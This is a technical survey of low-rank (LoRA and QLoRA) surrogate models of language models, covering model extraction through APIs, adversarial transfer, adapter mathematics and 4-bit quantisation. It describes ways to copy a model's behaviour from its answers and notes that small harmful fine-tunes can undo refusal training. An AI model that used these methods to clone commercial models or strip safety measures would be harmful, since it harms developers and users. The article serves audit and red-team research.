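# Low-rank surrogate models of large language models for security analysis: LoRA, QLoRA, cost and fidelity

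## What a surrogate model is and why security analysts build one

A surrogate model is a model that an analyst controls and has trained to behave like another model, the target, whose inner workings the analyst usually cannot see. Security researchers have built surrogates of image and text classifiers since the mid-2010s. Large language models long seemed too big for an outsider to copy, until developers published capable models openly and researchers learned to adapt them by training only a small set of added weights. One widely used way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Its quantised form, QLoRA, saves memory by storing the rest of the model in fewer bits. The study of these surrogates combines research on efficient fine-tuning, model extraction (copying a model through its answers) and transfer (the tendency of inputs that cause failures in one model to cause failures in others),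 and has no single founding paper.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues (2024) write in *Securing Large Language Models* that a model usually has between millions and trillions of them.

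Developers set these weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust all of them on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, until the model predicts that text well. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a far smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions or translating code. A fine-tuned model's base model is the pretrained model it started from. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline requests its developer considers harmful. It tends to suppress an ability rather than delete it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which further fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures.

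### What an interface withholds

Many companies keep their models' weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API) that takes a prompt and returns text. Security analysts who have only this access cannot run a large class of tests.

Some tests need gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. Analysts can use gradients to guide a search for inputs that make the model fail, and must rely on cruder searches without them. Gradient-guided search is harder with language models than with image models because text is made of discrete units, but approximations exist. Other tests need internal states, the intermediate values a model computes on the way to its answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's views. An auditor who sees just the model's answers can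 argue that it is not sycophantic only by collecting conversations and finding no pandering in them. Internal states would let the auditor check whether the model represents the user's politics at all, and finding that it does not would be much stronger evidence.

A third group of tests needs only the model's answers, but a great many of them. Money, rate limits and the provider's tolerance for heavy querying constrain the query budget, which is the number of prompts an analyst may send. Analysts want to run so many queries partly because no finite number can establish that a failure is absent.

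The table sets out the three levels of access that matter here, with the tests that Casper and colleagues assign to each.

| Access | What the analyst sees | Tests that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The written answers | Test sets, manual probing, searches without gradients, trying inputs found on another model |
| Token probabilities | The answers and the probabilities of candidate tokens | Searches that those probabilities guide |
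| Full weights | Weights, gradients and internal states | Gradient-based searches, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |

Some arrangements fall in between. For example, a developer may let an auditor run any computation on the weights but not copy them.

The term "black-box" covers more than one row of this table. Casper and colleagues use it only for access to inputs and outputs, and call access to sampling probabilities "grey-box". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which discusses access in AI auditing, also treats log-probabilities as a separate level. But *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) called a service black-box if users could only query it, even when it returned precise confidence values with each prediction. A result on a "black-box" model may therefore have relied on information that a text-only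 analyst lacks.

### How a surrogate fills the gap

The surrogate gives the analyst full access to a model that resembles the target. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the procedure formally. Within the query budget, the analyst sends prompts x₁, …, xₙ to the target T and records the answers T(x₁), …, T(xₙ). The analyst then trains the surrogate S to minimize the sum of L(S(xᵢ), T(xᵢ)) over all the prompts, where L measures how far apart two answers are. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Papers on the subject also call the target the victim or teacher, and the surrogate a substitute, proxy or student.

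The formula compares only answers, so two models with quite different weights can score equally well on it. For that reason, *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying models that grade other models' work, separates extracting a model's functionality from extracting components such as its weights or architecture. The surrogates discussed here copy functionality. The analyst then examines the surrogate's gradients and internal states, and whether these reveal anything about the target must be tested.

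*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that any auditor should have at least query access, the weakest form of access to a trained model, because querying yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. A surrogate alone can't provide that evidence, which is a real drawback. It therefore makes sense to search on the surrogate, where runs are inexpensive and every internal value is visible, and use the query budget to confirm the findings against the target.

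### What the analyst may or may not know

An analyst's access to a target model is separate from the analyst's knowledge of it. Vassilev lists an attacker's capabilities and knowledge under different headings in slides on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the distinction is equally useful to an auditor. Two analysts with the same text-only access may be in very different positions, depending on three facts about the target.

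An analyst who knows which open model a company fine-tuned can start the surrogate from the same weights and then needs to copy only the company's changes. Often the analyst knows less. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark of extraction methods, allow the attacker public information about the target's application domain or model family, but no parameters, token probabilities or implementation details.

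The fine-tuning data is normally private, and published experiments differ in how much knowledge of it they assume. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that many earlier extraction studies required some prior knowledge of the target's data distribution, architecture or output probabilities. Their own method required none of these. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), on copying text-classification services, also allowed the queries to differ from the target's training data and the copy to have a different architecture.

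The third fact is the fine-tuning method. The target's developer may have changed every weight (full fine-tuning), trained a LoRA adapter or used some other procedure, and the written answers do not show which. The analyst's own use of LoRA is not evidence of how the target was fine-tuned.

The service behind an interface may include input and output filters as well as a model, and Casper and colleagues point out that an outside auditor cannot study these filters separately from the rest of the system. If a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the analyst still records a refusal, and a surrogate trained on that record learns to imitate the model and filter together.

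These unknowns are independent of one another, and a success that depended on knowing one of them is weak evidence about cases where it is hidden.

### Two meanings of "smaller"

LoRA restricts the change that training makes to a model, not the size of the model, and descriptions of LoRA surrogates as "low-dimensional" or "small" confuse the two. The base model's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only an adapter, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. A surrogate built on an 8-billion-parameter base still has all 8 billion parameters, plus the adapter's, and uses all of them to produce each token.

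A surrogate is smaller than its target when the analyst chooses a smaller base model. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers of a 70-billion-parameter one and, in a second set of experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the answers of a 72-billion-parameter one. These surrogates would have been just as small if the experimenters had retrained every weight. An analyst with enough hardware could also put a LoRA adapter on a 70-billion-parameter base and get a surrogate as large as the target. Quantisation reduces the number of bytes each weight occupies, but not the number of weights.

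The two reductions also carry different risks for security work. A small base model may lack abilities that the target has, so some of the target's failures cannot appear in it. A low-rank adapter, even on a large enough base, may be too constrained to reproduce the effects of the target's own fine-tuning. When a surrogate behaves differently from its target, the analyst needs to know which of these is the more likely cause.

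How small the base model can be depends on how much of the target's behavior the analyst wants to copy. Li and colleagues copied only particular skills, such as translating code between programming languages, using CodeT5 and CodeBERT, two models from a class they define as having between 0.1 and 7 billion parameters. Such a narrow surrogate may suit an analyst who is testing a coding assistant, but it would not show how the same target handles medical questions.

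### From copied classifiers to copied language models

The idea is older than large language models. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues studied commercial services that trained a predictive model on a customer's data and then sold predictions from it, and found that they could copy simple models almost exactly. A logistic regression on d input features has d + 1 unknown parameters, and the confidence value it returns is a known function of a weighted sum of the features. Each query therefore gives one linear equation, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for all the parameters. The researchers tested extraction on two models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service. The copies took 650 and 1,485 queries and agreed with their targets on every input tested. Extraction still worked for a variety of model types when a service returned only class labels, but it could take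 up to 100 times as many queries.

Nobody can solve for the weights of a large neural network in this way from its answers, but the next step in the history did not require them. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) built a copy only to find the target's failures. The target was a classifier of handwritten digits, hosted by the company MetaMind, that returned only a label. They trained a local substitute on those labels, used its gradients to construct altered images, and sent the images to the target. The substitute classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, while MetaMind reported 94.97% for the target on the company's own validation set, yet the target misclassified up to 84.24% of the altered images. A second substitute, which started from digits the researchers had drawn themselves, was only 67.00% accurate, and the target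 misclassified 78.72% of the images made with it.

In another test, on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced images that transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.42% accuracy. Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer had no strong correlation. This is encouraging for security analysis because it means a copy can be useful even if it is not very accurate. However, the result comes from small images, which can be altered imperceptibly, and text is harder to alter in this way.

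Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, applied extraction to pretrained language models. BERT was an openly published model that developers fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Krishna and colleagues assumed that the target and the copy both started from BERT, and trained the copy on the target's responses to text unrelated to the target's training data. On the review task, the copy reached 91.4% accuracy against the target's 93.1%, using 67,349 queries at an estimated cost of $62.35. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the copy reached 77.8% against 85.8%. The copies were almost as accurate when the target returned only labels, without probabilities (91.3% and 77.1%), whereas Tramèr and colleagues had found that withholding probabilities made simpler models much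 harder to extract.

On a question-answering task, their copy's answers matched the target's closely on ordinary questions, scoring 86.6 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap. The score fell to 59.2 on artificial questions, even though the copy had trained on questions of that kind. This drop matters to anyone who plans to test security on a copy, because security tests often use odd inputs. A later paper, *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), nevertheless used copies of BERT-based services to find inputs that fooled the originals, as Papernot and colleagues had done with images.

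According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), only a handful of companies in the world could mimic GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with a substitute. This holds for anyone who has to train the substitute from scratch. An analyst who starts with an open base model already has one that writes fluent text and follows instructions, and needs the target's answers only to move it closer to the target. Liu and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries in most of their comparisons, a small fraction of the number Krishna and colleagues used for sorting film reviews. How closely the resulting copy matches the target is a separate question from how well it performs, so the two need separate measurements.

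### Who builds surrogates

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, calls surrogate models proxy models. *Create Proxy AI Model*, its entry on the technique, gives three ways to get one: train it on representative data, replicate the target through its interface, or use an existing pretrained model as it is. The third requires no training by the analyst, so it is the natural baseline for the other two. A surrogate is worth training only if it predicts the target's failures better than the unmodified base model does. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed against an open-source model.

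The catalogue describes attackers, and Tramèr and colleagues name three motives for them: avoiding the fee for each query, learning about private training data, and getting past a model that screens for spam, malware or fraud. But the reasons MITRE gives for training a proxy, in *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts*, would apply equally to a red team (a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission). A proxy lets either group run tests that need more access to the target than they have, and run checks without touching the live system.

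Auditors can use surrogates with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues describe one proposal in which the developer gives auditors a mock version of the model. The auditors develop their tests with complete access to the mock version, and the developer then runs those tests on the real model. The target model's owner has the weights, so it doesn't need a surrogate for its own tests, but it may build one to learn how much an outsider could reproduce from the answers it sells.

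All of these people collect answers from the target, train a copy, examine it, and test their findings on the target. They differ in whether they have permission and in what they do with the results. Li and colleagues used their copies to find inputs that made OpenAI's models fail at coding tasks. They reported the inputs and their methods to the company, and published only examples that were already fixed. Liu and colleagues worked only with open-weight models and state that their benchmark does not authorise anyone to imitate a model. An analyst copying a commercial model must still comply with its licence and terms of service.

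## How a low-rank adapter changes a model

Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx, which the model uses in its next step. A LoRA adapter changes W by adding a correction that takes few numbers to describe.

### The formula

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method. For a pretrained matrix W with d rows and k columns, they use

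W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The analyst chooses the rank r, usually between 8 and 64, and a constant α. The fraction α/r sets how strongly the correction counts. Training adjusts B and A but not W.

The model can compute the correction in two steps. Matrix A reduces the k input numbers to r numbers, and B expands these to d numbers, which the model adds to Wx. The rank limits the directions of the change because the adapter's entire contribution passes through those r numbers.

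Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model initially gives exactly the same answers as the base model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for B contains A as a factor and the gradient for A contains B. With a random A, B changes at the first step, and changes to A begin to affect the output as B grows.

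After training, the analyst can compute W′ once and store it in place of W. The merged model has as many weights as the base model and runs at the same speed. Subtracting the correction restores W. An analyst can therefore keep one copy of the base model, attach a different adapter for each target, and remove the adapter to get back the base model, which is the baseline a surrogate has to outperform.

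### A worked example

Take a 4-by-4 matrix W with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a rank of 1 and an α of 2. Suppose training has produced the column B = (1, 0, 2, −1) and the row A = (0.1, 0.2, 0, −0.1). Each entry of BA is one number from B times one number from A, and α/r doubles it:

```
      W                     2BA                        W′
[ 1  0  0  0 ]   [  0.2   0.4   0  -0.2 ]   [  1.2   0.4   0  -0.2 ]
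[ 0  1  0  0 ] + [  0     0     0   0   ] = [  0     1     0   0   ]
[ 0  0  1  0 ]   [  0.4   0.8   0  -0.4 ]   [  0.4   0.8   1  -0.4 ]
[ 0  0  0  1 ]   [ -0.2  -0.4   0   0.2 ]   [ -0.2  -0.4   0   1.2 ]
```

The eight trained numbers changed nine of the sixteen entries, but they could not change those nine independently. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), A produces 0.2. Doubling this and multiplying by B gives (0.4, 0, 0.8, −0.4), so the output moves from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1.4, 1, 1.8, 0.6). For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), A produces zero and the output does not change. A rank-1 adapter responds to only one pattern in the input and can move the output only along one line.

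A rank-1 adapter therefore cannot make some simple changes. Suppose full fine-tuning raised the first two diagonal entries from 1 to 2 and changed nothing else. To do the same, a rank-1 adapter would need non-zero values in the first two places of both A and B, but these would also change two entries off the diagonal. A rank-2 adapter could make the change exactly.

### How many weights the adapter adds

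A rank-r adapter on a d-by-k matrix has r(d + k) trainable numbers. The saving is small in the example (8 instead of 16) but much larger at real sizes. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536 trainable numbers.

The same rule gives the total for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a feed-forward width of 14,336 for the 8B model. The model has 32 attention heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so its key and value matrices have 1,024 outputs each. Each layer has four attention matrices, which let the model draw on earlier tokens, and three feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately.

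| Matrix | Inputs and outputs | Trainable numbers at rank r |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 to 4,096 | 8,192r |
| Key | 4,096 to 1,024 | 5,120r |
| Value | 4,096 to 1,024 | 5,120r |
| Attention output | 4,096 to 4,096 | 8,192r |
| Feed-forward gate | 4,096 to 14,336 | 18,432r |
| Feed-forward up | 4,096 to 14,336 | 18,432r |
| Feed-forward down | 14,336 to 4,096 | 18,432r |
| Total for one layer | | 81,920r |
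| Total for 32 layers | | 2,621,440r |

The adapter has 20,971,520 trainable parameters at rank 8 (roughly 0.26% of the model), 41,943,040 at rank 16 (0.52%), and about 671 million at rank 256 (more than 8%). The feed-forward matrices account for two thirds of these parameters at any rank.

### Why a few directions can be enough

The idea for LoRA came partly from *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020), which measured how few numbers a developer has to train to teach a pretrained model a task. The researchers used a fixed random rule, rather than low-rank matrices, to convert a short list of d numbers into a change to all of the model's weights, and trained only the list. They repeated this with longer lists until the model reached 90% of full fine-tuning's score. The length of the shortest list that reaches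 this score is the task's intrinsic dimension.

The intrinsic dimension was often tiny. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million weights, to recognise paraphrases took 207 trainable numbers and about 3,700 training examples. Fine-tuning it to tell whether two questions mean the same thing took 774, with about 363,000 examples. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, required 1,608 and 8,030 for the same tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a model themselves and measured the intrinsic dimension of various tasks along the way. It fell as pretraining went on, and was higher for harder tasks throughout. They concluded that pretraining gives a model most of what it needs for such tasks, leaving little for fine-tuning to specify.

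This is weaker support for LoRA than it may look. The 90% threshold is generous, because if full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, 76.5% counts as success. The tasks also only required the model to choose a label. Moreover, training few numbers does not necessarily make a low-rank change. The random rule spreads its numbers over all the weights, so the resulting change to any one matrix will usually have full rank.

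Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the weight changes made in fine-tuning have low rank, and tested this on GPT-3 with adapters on only the query and value matrices. Accuracy at turning questions into database queries was 73.4% at rank 1, 73.5% at rank 64 and 73.8% with full fine-tuning. Accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another was 91.3%, 91.4% and 89.5%, respectively. The strongest direction was largely the same in a rank-8 adapter and a rank-64 one, but the others overlapped much less and may have been mostly noise.

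Hu and colleagues also compared the learned change with the frozen matrix. In one query matrix, a rank-4 change had a size of 6.91. The pretrained matrix had a size of 0.32 along the same directions, compared with 0.02 along random directions and 21.67 along its own strongest ones. Training had therefore amplified, by about twentyfold, directions that were already present but weak in the base model. If a target's developer mainly strengthened things the base model could already do, such as keeping to a format, a low-rank surrogate has a good chance of matching the target's behavior. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. For example, if the task were in a different language from the one used in pretraining, retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

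### Where a low rank falls short

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested LoRA on harder material. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text from the field. Instruction fine-tuning used up to 16 passes over a set of questions with answers (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for mathematics). They compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all attention and feed-forward matrices, and searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each method. The table shows the best scores, as the percentage of problems solved.

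| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 |

In continued pretraining, the gap between the adapter and full fine-tuning grew with the amount of data. The rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens of code to do about as well as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion. In instruction tuning, rank 256 closed most of the gap, but more typical ranks did not always do so. After four passes over the code instructions, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%. In mathematics, rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning at 62.4%. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because English word problems differ less from the pretraining text than code does. On a broad mixture of conversations and everyday tasks,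 even the lower ranks matched full fine-tuning.

They then measured the change that full fine-tuning made. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces like the one in the worked example, and singular value decomposition finds these pieces and orders them by size. After only 0.25 billion tokens of code, explaining 90% of the variance in the change took 10 to 100 times as many pieces as a typical adapter has. The number rose with further training and was higher in feed-forward matrices than in attention matrices.

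A developer's large training run can thus move the weights in many more directions than a rank-16 adapter can, but the model's behavior may not depend on all of them. Biderman and colleagues caution that full fine-tuning may reach a high-rank solution even when a low-rank one exists. They also made this measurement only for continued pretraining, so the change from instruction fine-tuning may have a lower rank.

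LoRA also preserved more of the base model's abilities. On common-sense and science questions unrelated to the training, models fully fine-tuned on code instructions fell to 41.4%, compared with 50.9% for LoRA at rank 64. After training on mathematics, LoRA models at rank 256 lost nearly as much of their earlier ability as fully fine-tuned ones. The LoRA models also wrote more varied programs than the fully fine-tuned models, but less varied ones than the base model. However, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that models trained with ordinary LoRA still lost a substantial part of their earlier performance, and that penalising certain changes to the weights preserved about 4 percentage points of it.

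### Equal scores from different weights

A LoRA model that matches a fully fine-tuned one on a test may have reached that score differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the weights produced by the two methods. They used the Llama-2-7B models from Biderman and colleagues, a Llama model trained to follow instructions, and a small RoBERTa model that they trained on six classification tasks. For every weight matrix, they took the ten strongest directions after fine-tuning and checked how closely each resembled any direction in the pretrained matrix.

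Shuttleworth and colleagues found that after full fine-tuning, nearly every strong direction had a close match in the base model. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of the base model's, and they call these intruder dimensions. Llama-2-7B had intruder dimensions at LoRA ranks up to 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none and looked much like full fine-tuning.

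One experiment tested the effect of intruder directions by weakening the strongest one in each matrix and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, reducing these directions to 30% of their strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting caused by fine-tuning. Weakening an ordinary direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is better evidence than a correlation because the intervention changed only the directions being tested. The intruder directions contribute little to the trained task and mostly harm performance on other tasks.

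The training settings affected how many intruders appeared. With α fixed at 8, models scored as well on their task as with α equal to 2r, but had more intruders and forgot more. LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but it forgot more at high learning rates. It also forgot more when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged the adapter after each one, because every task added its own intruders. An analyst who updates a surrogate with each new batch of answers, merging every time, may have the same problem. Training one new adapter from the base model on all the answers collected so far avoids it.

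Security analysts can't detect these differences from a score on the trained task. Two models may agree on ordinary prompts but diverge on unusual ones, and an internal direction that an analyst finds in the surrogate may be a product of LoRA that doesn't exist in the target.

### When LoRA keeps up

Thinking Machines Lab reported more favourable results for LoRA in *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512 on two large public datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. It tuned the learning rate for every condition and measured log loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct next token.

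High-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity. It concludes that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when the adapter covers all layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and has enough trainable parameters to store the information in the training data. The exception was very large batches, which hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning regardless of rank.

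Early work often did not meet the condition on layers. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. Thinking Machines Lab found that a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although both adapters had about 0.25 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues had also got most of their gains from adapting the feed-forward matrices.

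Researchers can now measure an adapter's capacity. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memory. On a very small model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter 3.40 and a rank-1 adapter 2.39. Among three adapters of nearly equal size, the one on feed-forward matrices stored 3.06 bits per parameter, the one on all matrices 2.99 and the one on attention matrices 2.03. In a Qwen model with half a billion weights, the feed-forward adapter stored more than four times as much per parameter as the attention adapter. At 2 bits each, the 42 million parameters of a rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B would hold about 10 megabytes, though nobody has measured this on a model that large.

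Other recent work also finds that capacity grows with rank. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that an adapter of fixed rank saturates as the number of facts it must store grows, and that a higher rank moves the saturation point. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) fits a power law that relates rank and text length to how well the model memorises a text. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that the final training loss fell from 1.127 at rank 4 to 0.991 at rank 32 for attention-only adapters trained on a 9-billion-parameter model with 10,000 instruction examples. These results measure how well an adapter fits its own training data, and a better fit does not guarantee better answers to new prompts.

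### Why the findings conflict

The amount of training data explains part of the disagreement. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that text carries about 1 bit of information per token and that a network stores about 2 bits per parameter. On these figures, a rank-256 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 1.3 billion bits, far less than the roughly 20 billion bits in 20 billion tokens. The lab accepts that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning in such cases, citing Biderman and colleagues.

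The results on code instructions are harder to reconcile. By the same estimate, those 73 million tokens would roughly fit into a rank-16 adapter, and Thinking Machines Lab considers the estimate too high for learning that carries over to new examples. Yet rank 16 did much worse than full fine-tuning in Biderman and colleagues' experiments. Both groups tuned the learning rate and adapted all layers, so neither choice can explain the gap, but their models, datasets and measures differed. Biderman and colleagues counted programs that passed their tests, and one wrong token can make a program fail while barely changing the average loss. This may account for much of the gap, but no experiment has settled the question.

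Studies also disagree about how to set α. With α fixed, the scaling factor α/r shrinks as the rank r grows. Biderman and colleagues found that at rank 256, an α of 512 worked better than an α of 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines Lab used an α of 32 at all ranks and could not improve on it. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) warns that with a constant α, training may settle on a low-rank solution even when r is large. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a proposed correction that divides α by the square root of r instead of r.

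The configured rank is therefore only an upper limit on the rank of the change. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured effective rank, which reflects how evenly a change is spread over its directions. They found it far below the configured rank, particularly in high-rank adapters. If rank 256 did not help, the task may have needed few directions, or the extra ones may never have been used in training.

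Comparisons between LoRA and its improved versions have often been careless. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers that proposed or studied improved versions. Fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate, and only one had varied learning rate, batch size and rank together. When Lee and colleagues properly tuned ordinary LoRA and nine improved versions, the best scores were within 1 to 2% of each other. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that the best batch size depends on the size of the dataset but hardly on rank or model size. An analyst with a few thousand answers should therefore be careful about copying settings from a much larger training run.

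Early claims that LoRA matches full fine-tuning have a similar weakness. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a 2022 re-examination that found earlier reports had used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to report its score. With separate data for the two steps and 10 to 20 repetitions, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. This small deficit would not matter for many commercial uses.

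### The limit this places on a surrogate

Suppose a developer fully fine-tuned a known open model, and an analyst trains an adapter on the same base. Their changes to the base weights differ in size and direction. Even if the analyst had the target's weights, the closest rank-16 adapter would keep only the sixteen largest components of the developer's change to each matrix. After a large training run, the discarded components could make up most of the change. The surrogate only has to match the target's answers, though, and a low-rank change that does so may exist. But the analyst can't assume that it does, and the continued-pretraining results are a reason for doubt when the target was trained on a large new body of text, such as a company's code or a medical library.

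The amount of information in the target's answers is a separate limit, and it is likely to be the tighter one when the query budget is small. Most of the comparisons by Liu and colleagues use a budget of 1,000 queries. If each answer were 500 tokens long, the answers would contain about 500,000 bits in total by Thinking Machines Lab's estimate. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, with 2.6 million parameters, could hold ten times as much. A higher rank cannot add information missing from the answers, and it may make it easier for the surrogate to memorise them.

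A low rank is most likely to be enough when the target was lightly fine-tuned and the analyst starts from the same base model. If the base models differ, the adapter also has to make up for differences in pretraining, which used far more data than any of the fine-tuning runs described here. In either case, the analyst should adapt the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices, and should train at more than one rank before concluding that the rank caused a mismatch with the target.

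## How quantisation cuts memory, and what the two methods save

LoRA cuts the number of weights that training changes, but the frozen weights still take up memory. In a large base model, they can exceed the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does the training. QLoRA stores the frozen weights in about a quarter of the space.

### What takes up memory in training

Full fine-tuning typically takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, a figure *LoRAFusion* (2025) also uses. The weight itself takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format, and its gradient takes 2 more. Adam, the most common optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes), keeps two 4-byte running averages for each weight. The remaining 4 bytes hold a 32-bit copy of the weight, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits.

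A frozen weight needs only its own 2 bytes. With LoRA, only the adapter's weights need the full 16.

Training also has to store activations, the internal states from the forward pass that the gradient calculation uses later. Their size depends mainly on the number and length of the examples the model processes at once, and neither LoRA nor QLoRA shrinks them much.

### How QLoRA stores the base model

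*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) cuts the memory for each frozen weight from 2 bytes to roughly half a byte by storing it in 4 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the method replaces each weight with one of 16 levels.

The method first splits each matrix into blocks of 64 weights. In each block it finds the largest absolute value, which becomes the block's scaling constant, and divides all 64 weights by it, so the results lie between −1 and 1. It then rounds each result to the nearest of the 16 levels and stores that level's 4-bit number. To restore a weight, the software looks up the level and multiplies it by the block's constant.

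Evenly spaced levels would suit these numbers badly, because pretrained weights cluster around zero. Dettmers and colleagues therefore designed the 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), whose levels are closer together near zero. They placed the levels so that each would receive about the same number of weights if the weights followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). They also wanted an exact zero, so they calculated the negative and positive halves separately and merged the two zeros that resulted. Rounded to four places, the levels are:

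```
-1.0000  -0.6962  -0.5251  -0.3949  -0.2844  -0.1848  -0.0911   0
 0.0796   0.1609   0.2461   0.3379   0.4407   0.5626   0.7230   1.0000
```

The assumption of a normal distribution holds fairly well. When Dettmers and colleagues tested the weights of each hidden unit in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model for normality, 7.5% of units failed, compared with the 5% expected by chance. They also compared formats by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Averaged over models of up to 13 billion parameters, perplexity was 27.41 with NF4, 29.48 with the better of two 4-bit floating-point formats and 34.34 with 4-bit integers.

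Elhoushi and Johnson (2025) report that *any4*, a 4-bit format whose quantisation levels adapt to the weights instead of being fixed in advance, is more accurate than NF4 on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral models.

### Quantising a block by hand

An example block of eight weights shows the rounding. The largest absolute value in the block is 0.20, so the method divides every weight by 0.20.

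| Weight | Divided by 0.20 | Nearest level | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0796 | 0.0159 | −0.0041 |
| −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.2844 | −0.0569 | −0.0069 |
| 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.5626 | 0.1125 | +0.0025 |
| −0.20 | −1.00 | −1.0000 | −0.2000 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.3379 | 0.0676 | −0.0024 |
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| −0.13 | −0.65 | −0.6962 | −0.1392 | −0.0092 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.7230 | 0.1446 | −0.0154 |

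The weight with the largest absolute value always keeps its exact value. The largest error here is on 0.16, which loses almost a tenth of its value because it falls in the wide gap between the two highest levels.

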